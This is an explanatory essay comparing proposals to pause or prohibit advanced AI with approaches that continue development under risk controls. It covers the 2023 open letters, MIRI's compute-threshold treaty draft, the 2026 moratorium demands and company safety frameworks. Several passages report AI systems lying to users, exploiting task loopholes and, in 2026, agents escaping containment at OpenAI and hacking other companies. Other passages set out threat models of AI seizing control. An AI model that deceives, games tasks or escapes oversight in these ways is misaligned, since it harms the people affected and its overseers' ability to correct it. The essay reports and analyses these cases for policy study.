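# Calls to Pause Advanced AI and Calls to Reduce Its Risks

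## Two open letters in 2023 and the difference between them

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter signed by a group of researchers and business leaders. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then the newest model from OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Ten weeks later, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement is a single sentence, which says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

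The two organisations had much the same worry but framed it differently, meaning that they attached different requests to it. The Institute wanted particular work to stop for a time, while the Center wanted people to treat a danger as serious and left open what anyone should do about it. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the field's best-known researchers, advised on the Institute's letter and also signed the Center's sentence, so one person can accept both framings.

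People who fear advanced AI have argued over these requests ever since. A pause is a temporary stop to some or all work that makes the most capable models more capable. A moratorium is a pause that governments impose or agree to, usually until stated conditions are met. Risk mitigation means measures, such as testing, security and reporting, that lower the chance or severity of harm while development continues.

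### The worry behind both letters

Both letters concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them. OpenAI, Meta and regulators were already using the term in 2023 to distinguish the largest and potentially riskiest models from less capable technology (Axios, *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, 2023). A program that only reads X-rays is not frontier AI, however well it reads them. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but would not be one today.

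Developers train a frontier model by running an enormous number of calculations over a large body of data to adjust the model's internal settings. Training compute is the total number of those calculations. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief for lawmakers published three weeks after the letter, says that a model like GPT-4 needed thousands of specialised chips running for months. The brief estimates that GPT-4 took about eight times the compute of the next largest model and some seventy times that of GPT-3.

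Compute matters for restraining AI because it roughly tracks what a model can do and governments can measure it. Few companies supply the chips, and the largest data centres draw so much power that they are detectable from space, as Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, pointed out to Albergotti (2023) in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*. But compute becomes a less reliable measure over time, as better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer calculations. Tegmark expected that trend to go a long way, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts.

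Alignment is the task of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. The Institute's letter rests on the view that developers had not achieved this, and that even the people who built the newest systems could not understand or reliably control them. These failings might be tolerable in a chatbot, but much less so in a superintelligence, an AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

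A chatbot might lead to a superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which people use AI models to build more capable successors, which then do the same. Tegmark argues that once machines do AI research better than people, very large improvements should follow very quickly. The evidence in mid-2023 was modest. In a newsletter a week after its statement, the Center for AI Safety cited a study in which programmers finished tasks 55 per cent faster with an AI coding assistant, and an experiment in which Google researchers improved a language model by training it on its own most confident answers. In both cases, AI sped up parts of the work, but people were still in charge of it.

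The combined fear is that competing companies will train increasingly capable models faster than anyone learns to align them, until the models do most of the work of building their successors and people can no longer correct a mistake. The worst outcome would be extinction. The Institute's letter also lists nearer-term harms, including propaganda and the automation of jobs.

### Six questions for telling calls apart

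Six months after the pause letter, David Manheim, who supports an international moratorium on dangerous models, complained that most of the debate lacked specifics. *What's in a Pause?* (Manheim, 2023) argues that it means little to agree or disagree with a policy that has no details. Six questions help identify those details, and the answers are very different for the two 2023 letters.

| Question | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 |
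|---|---|---|
| What is restrained? | Training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 | No answer |
| For whom? | All AI laboratories; in practice, the few able to train such systems | No answer beyond the word "global" |
| What triggers it? | Nothing further; the pause should start at once | No answer |
| How long does it last? | At least six months | No answer |
| What ends it? | Unclear: the date, or shared safety protocols | No answer |
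| Who enforces it? | The laboratories themselves, then governments if the laboratories do not act quickly | No answer |

The pause letter is strongest on scope. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study of the signatories' motives, describes the call as very precise, which is fair when applied to what the Institute left out of the pause. Companies could keep selling their existing products, and research on making existing models safer could continue, as could nearly all other AI work.

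The limit itself was less clear, because the letter doesn't explain how to tell whether an unfinished model will be more powerful than GPT-4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, objected that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (quoted in Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) partly addressed the problem by suggesting that a pause could cover training runs above some threshold of compute, but it gave no figure.

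The letter leaves unclear whether the pause would end after a set time or only once a condition was met. It asks for a pause of at least six months, during which laboratories would write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". If the protocols were not ready after six months, the words "at least" would allow the pause to continue but not require it. In its April brief, the Future of Life Institute described its request as a pause until such protocols were in place. That is a much heavier demand, because nobody then knew how to prove a frontier model safe to that standard. The letter's text allows both readings, so one person could have signed it believing it asked for a six-month break and another believing it asked for a halt of unknown length.

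The letter requires the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key actors, but it doesn't say how to verify the pause, which governments should step in, or which laws they should use. The April brief proposed some of the missing measures, including chips with built-in software that would alert regulators to unauthorised training runs, and government monitoring of data centres. None of these measures was ready in the spring of 2023. Manheim concluded that an immediate, temporary pause was impossible to monitor, let alone enforce, even if most of the parties agreed to it.

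The extinction statement calls for a lower risk of extinction and ranks that risk beside two other dangers, but it contains no instructions for companies or governments. Someone who wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence can sign it, and so can an executive who thinks good internal testing will be enough. It is also compatible with the Institute's request, since a pause would be one way to reduce the risk.

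Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, went a little further in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). He spoke of guardrails, new institutions and global action on the scale of past cooperation against nuclear war, but still named no binding rule.

### Why the organisers chose these words

The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the pause letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and other experts, and with the heads of several AI-focused organisations. Other signatories saw it only when asked to sign. In its answers to questions, the Institute explained that the organisers believed the leading companies would like to pause but felt pressure to keep up with one another, and that a public commitment by all of them would remove this pressure. The letter also cited OpenAI's earlier statement that at some point it might be important for the most advanced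 efforts to limit the growth of the compute they used, and responded, "That point is now."

The six-month pause was a compromise. The organisers thought six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but they admitted that the new regulators and audits they wanted would take longer to set up. They meant the pause to start that work and give it political momentum. Their precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, where biologists who had halted certain experiments agreed on rules for resuming them safely.

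Speaking to Albergotti in September 2023, Tegmark denied ever having expected an immediate pause and said the key goal was to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. This was a more modest aim than the Institute had stated in March, when it called a pause by the competing companies its "central hope". The two accounts are compatible, since one can hope for a pause without expecting it. But Tegmark was speaking just as the six months ended without a pause, when the more modest aim was easier to claim.

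The Center for AI Safety had a more modest aim. The page that carries its statement explains that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the sentence was meant to create common knowledge of how many experts shared the concern. Common knowledge means that people who hold a view also know that the others hold it. Hendrycks told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that many in the field had such worries but expressed them only in private. The Center showed the text to a few prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. It then reached the large laboratories, where employees began to sign.

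Hendrycks kept the statement to one sentence because he wanted to unite experts who might disagree about which risks mattered or what to do about them. He told Roose that "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He gave Meyer a more practical reason, that people object to small details in long statements. The Center left its own policy views out of the statement. In the newsletter a week later, it backed legal liability for developers whose systems cause harm and giving humans the power to override an AI system's decisions.

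The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, whereas the March letter, as Time reported, had lacked the most powerful people at the AI companies. But a signature on the statement is evidence only that the signer thinks the danger is real, not that they would accept a pause, a licence or an audit. A signature on the pause letter is better evidence of the signer's views on policy, though the Institute conceded that not all signatories agreed with the letter entirely. The Center has since drawn a similar contrast, describing its own statement as an attempt to establish consensus about risks and the Institute's letter as a call for a specific policy on a clear time frame.

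The two texts overlap, because much of the pause letter is about reducing risk. It calls for new regulators, tracking of large pools of compute, independent audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. By September, the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, was recommending in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) that governments register large concentrations of compute and license the most powerful systems before release. Anthony Aguirre, the Institute's executive director, was by then telling Axios about hopes of "slowing down" development through a summit in Britain. A supporter of risk mitigation could accept nearly all of the Institute's proposals. The disagreement is over whether companies should be allowed to keep training more capable models while governments and researchers carry out those proposals.

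No laboratory paused. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up. They went on to build models far more powerful than GPT-4.

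## The case for halting development

The pause letter asked AI laboratories to pause voluntarily, and none did. Most people who want a halt now want governments to impose one. One of the fullest versions of their argument is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). Its four authors all work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and that now campaigns for a worldwide stop.

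### Why a stop instead of better safeguards

Scher and colleagues accept that AI could wreck economies, provoke wars or help someone build a biological weapon, but they think humanity would probably survive all of that. They argue that a system able to take control from people permanently would be more dangerous, because nobody could then correct the mistake. Such a system might cause human extinction by acting to stop people from building a rival to it, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that did not include human survival.

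People usually make a technology safer by learning from its accidents. If the first serious AI accident could kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it, even a modest probability looks intolerable. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 per cent. They add that nuclear regulators insist on strict safeguards against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

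The 10 per cent figure is uncertain. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, which the paper cites, 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task, so most put it lower. One person's estimates can also vary. Geoffrey Hinton has suggested telling governments that the risk is 10 per cent over 20 years, and has also put it above 50 per cent. But the argument depends only on the risk being too large to ignore, and the survey supports that.

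Supporters of a halt also hold that nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than its makers. A model's behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numerical weights set during training. No one can read these weights well enough to predict how the model will act in an unfamiliar situation, or edit them by hand to give it a chosen goal. Developers can't reliably control even today's less capable models. Users get round restrictions with carefully worded requests, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks or lie to users despite efforts to train this out of them.

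These failures show that present methods are unreliable, but they don't rule out better ones. Scher and colleagues say they will not fully defend the claim that alignment will come too late, and argue instead that success is too uncertain to gamble on. Their objection to relying on tests is harder to answer. They argue that the worst difficulties may appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure, in which case good behaviour in weaker models would be weak evidence of how those systems will behave.

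Events in 2026 added evidence for the claim that AI capabilities are outrunning safeguards. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke loose inside OpenAI in May, reached the internet and by July were hacking other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that a UN-backed scientific panel warned in September that safeguards were "unravelling". The Hugging Face attack happened during a test that OpenAI was running, so it is direct evidence that a leading developer failed to contain its own agents. It is weaker evidence of irreversible harm, because people could investigate and respond afterwards.

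Recursive self-improvement could widen the gap quickly. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median estimates for when AI research will be automated range from 2028 to 2033, and they think the resulting feedback loop might produce a substantially superhuman system within months or a few years.

Advocates want a halt to bind everyone because even developers who fear AI may not stop on their own. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, and Elon Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race because it would happen without him. Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem, because a company that stops alone loses its place without reducing the danger. Countries face the same difficulty. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about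 six months. If the two countries paused together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor might need a couple of years.

A reader could accept all of this and still prefer licences and inspections. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body", so an inspector would have no sound standard to apply. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about this point. Inspectors can tighten the rules as they learn if alignment methods improve steadily and fail in small, visible ways, but even an honest inspector could approve a fatal system if the methods work up to some level of capability and then fail badly.

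Scher and colleagues also do not want to wait until the danger is plain, because developers have no reliable way to predict when a dangerous ability will appear. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments must control how people run it as well as how they train its successors, which requires much more intrusive supervision. Chips also spread to more places every year, and states may begin to build secret facilities.

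### A prohibition on superintelligence alone

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence with more than 800 signatories, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which could end only after the public strongly supported the work and a "broad scientific consensus" held that developers would do it safely and keep the system under control. Tens of thousands of people had signed by the end of the year.

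The signatories specify what to restrain and what would end the restraint, which answers two of the six questions that the 2023 letters raised. They do not say who would enforce the prohibition or at what point in its work a company would violate it.

The organisers would still allow a great deal of AI. In the Institute's account of the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence* (Hardin, 2026), the signatories want controllable tools for health, energy and education "rather than slowing down AI development". In a supporting comment there, Yoshua Bengio accepts superintelligence as a possible outcome, but wants scientists to work out first how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", and the public to have a much stronger say. Jon Wolfsthal, a former official at the US National Security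 Council, says developers and their funders must know that such a system cannot escape human control before anyone releases it.

Stuart Russell, who signed the proposal, said it "is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He called it a requirement for adequate safety measures on a technology that its own developers believe has a significant chance of causing human extinction. Similarly, a company may not sell a new medicine until it has shown that the medicine is safe, and few people would call that rule a moratorium on medicine.

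Russell's description fits the scientific condition better than the public one. Even if researchers proved beyond dispute that a particular superintelligence would be safe, the statement would keep it illegal until the public wanted it. Anthony Aguirre defended this requirement for public consent at the launch, complaining that the developers had never asked humanity whether their project was acceptable. Whatever the signatories call their proposal, in legal terms they are asking for a prohibition that can be lifted.

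*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) makes the same demand. A coalition of more than 900 individuals and 313 organisations has signed it since March 2026. The demand is one of 33 principles, and most of the others concern risk mitigation or consumer protection. The signatories want powerful systems to have off-switches, and they want highly autonomous systems that might escape control to be independently reviewed before development. They want AI-generated content to be labelled, chatbots to be tested for effects on mental health, and executives to face criminal penalties if their systems cause catastrophic harm. They also reject any design that lets a system copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.

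The 2026 declaration's version of the prohibition is slightly weaker than the 2025 original because of one changed word. The 2025 signatories required a consensus that superintelligence "will be done" safely, while the declaration requires a consensus that it "can be done" safely. If scientists agreed that a safe method exists but doubted that a hurried company would follow it, they would meet the declaration's scientific condition but not the original one.

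### A moratorium on all frontier AI

The broadest recent demand came from outside the AI safety movement. On 29 September 2026, more than 60 civil society organisations and experts called for an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium on frontier AI*). They work on digital rights, labour, racial and gender justice, and the environment. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press-freedom organisation in the group, published the text in *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026).

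The coalition defines frontier AI as "advanced or autonomous AI models" with the potential to cause severe or widespread harm to humans. Definitions of frontier AI are usually based on capability instead. The coalition's definition might cover a modest model that helps criminals commit fraud on a large scale, and exclude a very capable one if its makers could show that it was harmless, though the coalition doesn't say who would judge.

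Its demands cover three groups:

- Governments should impose the moratorium on developing, financing and selling frontier models, and begin negotiating a binding international agreement.
- Companies should immediately cease development, deployment and sale, and cooperate fully with independent regulators and assessors.
- Investors should pause their financing, disclose their exposure, and press the companies they own to stop.

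This proposal covers deployment and sale, so it would be far more disruptive than the 2023 letter, which did not apply to existing products. A business that relies on a current frontier model would lose access to it.

The coalition would keep the moratorium in place until five conditions hold:

1. Independent assessors certify advanced and autonomous models before release, against international safety and human rights standards, and confirm that containment and shutdown work.
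2. Companies disclose what they spend on development and on safety, along with serious incidents, known risks, failed tests and the corrections they made.
3. Companies carry out continuing human rights and environmental checks across their supply chains, with civil and criminal liability for firms and executives.
4. Governments prohibit capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including recursive self-improvement that could outrun people's ability to contain it.
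5. Strict controls apply to AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

The coalition's reasoning also differs from MIRI's. It mentions experts' warnings of an existential threat but focuses on harms it says are already happening, including mass fraud, surveillance, the loss of entry-level jobs and the concentration of wealth. It takes the regulation of pharmaceuticals and aviation as its model. Media Rights Agenda and its co-signatories argue that developers have now admitted the need to slow down, and that voluntary promises have failed before.

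This gives the moratorium a clearer path to being lifted than the prohibition has. Legislatures could meet most of the five conditions by passing and enforcing laws, without any breakthrough in alignment. The exception is proof that containment and shutdown work, which depends on engineering that may not exist for the most capable agents. After the moratorium ended, the fourth condition would keep a narrower ban on uncontrollable systems in force.

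### An indefinite worldwide stop

Yudkowsky and MIRI base their case on a much more pessimistic forecast. According to its *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), MIRI has worked since 2024 to persuade officials and the public that a global halt is needed, and in 2026 it published an article in *The Hill* asking the US government to lead one.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which Yudkowsky helped to write, argues that AI progress has no natural ceiling at the human level. It cites the board game Go, in which programs went within about a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. It also argues that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. It therefore predicts human extinction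 if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, and calls for an aggressive policy response.

Some of these steps are better supported than others. The example of Go supports the claim about the ceiling, but Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and much of science and politics has neither. The argument depends most on the claim about goals. Developers' inability to choose a system's goals precisely does not necessarily make those goals fatal to people, since a system with flawed aims might still accept correction. Scher and colleagues respond that a very capable system pursuing goals that don't specifically include human survival could destroy people as a side effect. Someone who doubts this can still support a halt because of a 10 per cent risk, but the doubt matters a great deal in deciding whether a careful developer should be allowed to continue.

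MIRI makes no exception for careful developers. Its *Summary* of its draft treaty warns that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if "anyone, anywhere" builds a superhuman AI by present methods. On that view, a country would gain nothing by finishing first, because its people would die along with everyone else, and a democracy would have no more reason to race than a dictatorship.

"Indefinite" here means without a fixed end date. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares limited their prediction to techniques and understanding remotely like today's, so a real advance in understanding could change it. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last decades if necessary. They concede that a pause of about five years might substantially reduce the risk, but they don't trust it to be enough.

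MIRI asks for less than the civil society coalition in one respect. Its draft treaty would let people keep using existing AI models under supervision, because MIRI mainly fears systems that nobody has yet trained. The coalition is also worried about current harms and would take existing models off the market.

### How to ban a system that does not exist

A superintelligent system is defined by what it can do, which nobody can test until someone has built it. If the argument for a halt is right, enforcing a ban at that point would be too late. A law against superintelligence therefore has to restrict earlier work, at a stage when the people doing it may not know what they will produce.

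Even the finished system is hard to define. Hardin describes superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, while Scher and colleagues require it to be substantially smarter than humans at all of them. A system that surpassed every mathematician, programmer and chemist but negotiated badly could be illegal under the first definition and legal under the second.

Scher and colleagues set out to show what the 2025 prohibition "could look like in practice". Since no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training, they limit the ingredients. Their main limit is on training compute, which they count in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single arithmetic steps a computer performs:

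| Size of training run | Rule in the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed only with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |

A limit on unmonitored chips would help enforce these thresholds. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a small hidden cluster could therefore train a modest model but would struggle to train a forbidden one.

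The draft agreement solves the timing problem with a legal presumption that any unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to create superintelligence. An inspector would then have to prove only how many operations were used to train a model, not what the model might have become. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a numerical limit of this kind in 1974, when they capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

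The rule also forbids a great deal of harmless work. By the paper's estimates, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and gpt-oss-120B, a model from OpenAI that anyone can download, took about 5 × 10²⁴. Neither is a superintelligence, yet a company could not train either from scratch under the draft. Scher and colleagues accept this because nobody knows what scale is dangerous, and they consider a limit set too high far worse than one set too low.

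Better algorithms also weaken a fixed limit on compute. The paper cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could reach it without anyone's approval. Progress can also come in jumps, as with the transformer, the design behind most current language models, which cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

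For this reason the draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is "normally a bad idea". The restriction would cover work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, but not applications such as self-driving cars. The definition is much less exact here. A technique that hospital researchers devise to read scans more efficiently may also make a general model more efficient, and counting operations cannot show which kind of research it was. An international technical body would have to decide, and would keep a list of approved methods for the larger permitted training runs.

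Training limits also don't stop developers from getting better results from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each problem, a practice called inference scaling. This gap has grown since Scher and colleagues chose their numbers. They saw early signs of inference scaling in OpenAI's reasoning models and warned that their scheme might not hold up if governments delayed. In August 2026 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published a research project on what the practice means for thresholds based on training compute.

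Some campaigners now want governments to restrict recursive self-improvement instead of banning superintelligence itself. On 24 September 2026, three AI governance groups urged states to limit it, in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). On the same day, Aguirre called for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement", and for licences before development and release. An inspector inside a company could observe recursive self-improvement before a superintelligence existed, which is an advantage over a ban on superintelligence.

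But a rule against AI self-improvement would also have to define the activity. Programmers already use AI agents for software tasks that last hours, and some of that software helps to build the next model. A strict rule would forbid ordinary coding assistance at AI companies. If the rule applied only to self-improvement that might outpace efforts to contain it, as the civil society coalition proposes, officials would have to judge when control was about to fail. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* uses the word "autonomously", which helps define the limit, but a company could avoid the rule by having one employee approve each step. A workable law would probably need a measurable limit here too, such as the share of research that models may do without human review, and none of these texts provides one.

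A law can identify forbidden work in advance if it draws the line well short of superintelligence. As Scher and colleagues design it, a ban on superintelligence alone would stop the training of new frontier models, possibly for decades. The 2025 signatories may have endorsed such a ban, though some who signed in favour of controllable tools might reject it, and Russell's remark about a moratorium would be hard to apply to it.

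### Could scientists ever reach a consensus?

Critics can object that the 2025 statement is in effect a permanent ban. If the prohibition lasts until AI researchers agree, it may never end, because they disagree about whether superintelligence is close, whether it is dangerous and whether alignment is difficult.

The wording is less demanding than this suggests, because a broad consensus can exist with dissenters, as it does on many scientific questions that governments act on. Scher and colleagues also suggest conditions that outsiders could check. Alignment researchers would need a record, over several years, of solving the problems they set themselves, and established agreement that their methods work. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models. Much of today's disagreement persists because no such record exists, and a good one could persuade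 people who would not be swayed by further argument.

If scientists studied the question for decades and still disagreed about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, that disagreement would be a reason not to build one. The objection to delay is strongest for people who think the danger is slight, since they see drawbacks and little benefit in each year of waiting, and much weaker for anyone who accepts that the harm would be irreversible.

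The 2025 signatories did not name a body to declare that a consensus exists, and the choice of its members could decide the result. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for companies that would profit from lifting the ban, while some of the most committed alignment researchers have spent years arguing for a ban.

Another difficulty is that if the hardest alignment problems appear only in very capable systems, as the case for a halt assumes, researchers barred from building such systems cannot show that they have solved them. The Asilomar biologists could resume their experiments under containment and learn from the results, but it may be impossible to test a superintelligence that way. Scher and colleagues offer a partial solution. One of their possible conditions for lifting the restrictions is a single, cautious development project with global monitoring. Scientists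 could then examine each modest increase in capability before allowing the next. They would have to agree only that the next step was safe, but they would still need to recognise the last safe step before passing it.

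## The case for continuing under risk controls

People who prefer risk mitigation want AI companies to proceed now, in cautious steps like those Scher and colleagues would consider only after a halt. They think developers can find most dangers early enough to address them, and that waiting has large downsides.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei defended this approach in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He warns that biological risks may soon follow the cyber risks that have already appeared, and that serious risks from autonomous AI may come soon after.

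### Why supporters would not stop

Amodei expects AI's greatest humanitarian benefits in medicine, where it could multiply the number of new drugs entering trials, make those drugs safer and more effective, and produce treatments for diseases that have none. His forecast depends on general systems far beyond today's, which he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", though people who want to ban only superintelligence believe more limited tools could achieve the same results. The same ability would produce both the benefits and the dangers, so anyone who doubts that such systems are near has reason to give less weight to both.

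Supporters also argue that AI's various risks need different treatment. A filter that blocks requests for help with a pathogen does not stop a model from sabotaging its developer's code. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore has separate thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, sabotage by misaligned models, and automated research. Some dangers are also easier to defend against than others. A company can let defenders use a new model to repair software flaws before attackers get it, whereas Amodei thinks attackers may have a strong advantage in biology. A general halt would treat all these risks alike. The case for separate treatment is weakest for automated research because, as Anthropic acknowledges, faster AI progress could bring on all the other threats very quickly.

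Amodei argues that lawmakers who act before they understand a risk write bad rules. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them. Anthropic had the same problem with its own policy. With a fixed list of requirements, 95 per cent of the compliance effort could easily go to minor matters while some of the biggest risks were still missed. Amodei therefore supported laws requiring companies to disclose their tests and safety procedures. He began to support binding controls in 2026, after Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models were a real danger to computer security.

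This sequence works only if the law can catch up once the evidence appears. Amodei concedes that Congress can take several years to act, and he worries that current efforts are at least a year behind the technology. If a danger can grow from visible to uncontrollable in less time than that, lawmakers who wait for evidence will act too late.

The remaining argument is that those who halted would fall behind those who continued. Anthropic warns that if one developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Amodei applies the argument to countries, comparing a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. He wants democracies to keep their lead by denying advanced chips to their adversaries.

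This is a strong objection to a unilateral pause, in which one company or country stops whether or not its rivals do. Scher and colleagues accept it, which is why they want a treaty. A critic who used it against a halt that bound everyone would have to show that countries could not agree on one or enforce it.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a company's published rules on which abilities in a model trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the earliest, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The basic design has five steps:

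1. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur to make a biological weapon.
2. Testers measure how close a model comes to that ability, trying hard to draw out everything it can do.
3. The company sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its existing precautions would no longer be enough.
4. It states which safeguards a model past the threshold needs. These may include filters on the model's answers, protection against theft of its weights, and monitoring of its actions.
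5. If the safeguards are not ready, the company holds back the release, or stops developing the model, until they are.

OpenAI applied these steps to cyberattacks in 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework*, first published in 2023, has two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

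OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) classifies a model as Critical if, without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit breaks into software through a flaw that its makers don't yet know about. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal.

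On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it was still developing. Without waiting for proof that Astra had the ability, the company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, describes a wider slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The new monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing it covered.

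OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, set out a plan to let only a group of testers use the model's most advanced cyber abilities at first. Two days later, less than four weeks after the warning, OpenAI released Astra. It was the company's first Critical model and had stronger protections against harmful use, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

Supporters of safety frameworks can cite OpenAI here as a company that found a danger, stopped some of its work, paid for safeguards and still delivered its product. But OpenAI set the threshold itself and decided when its safeguards were good enough. It was also reacting to the attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. Before that attack, OpenAI had not monitored every training run in which its models used tools, so it added some safeguards on internal work only after a serious failure.

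Anthropic's policy tries to set a measurable limit, which campaigners against recursive self-improvement have not done. Anthropic will treat the threshold for automated research as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. The doubling refers to results, not staff productivity. If a normal year brought a ninefold gain, from three times the compute and algorithms three times as efficient, a year at double speed would bring about an 81-fold gain.

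Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026 and admits it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July wording, steady progress does not count as a doubling, even if it would have been far slower without AI's help. Models could therefore take over a large share of the research without crossing the threshold, as long as they could not replace the whole staff and progress did not accelerate.

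Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy, and the February 2026 rewrite changed the fifth step. The company had previously committed to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level regardless of what its rivals did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally.

Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model, if necessary, when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It makes the same promise for when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. It must also publish a report every three to six months explaining why it believes its models' benefits justify their risks.

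### Is a scaling policy already a pause?

The fifth step is a conditional pause. In October 2023, a month after Anthropic published its first policy, people who feared advanced AI debated whether such a policy could substitute for the pause the Future of Life Institute had requested.

In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger argued that a responsible scaling policy (RSP) could serve as a pause. Hubinger was a research scientist at Anthropic who had helped draft its RSP and had earlier spent three years at MIRI. He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of what would end it, and should ask companies and governments to write that condition into a scaling policy. In his view, anyone without such a condition wants a stop rather than a pause. He sympathised with that position but thought it unrealistic, because companies and governments resist giving up benefits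 they already have and will more readily promise to stop at some future level of AI capability.

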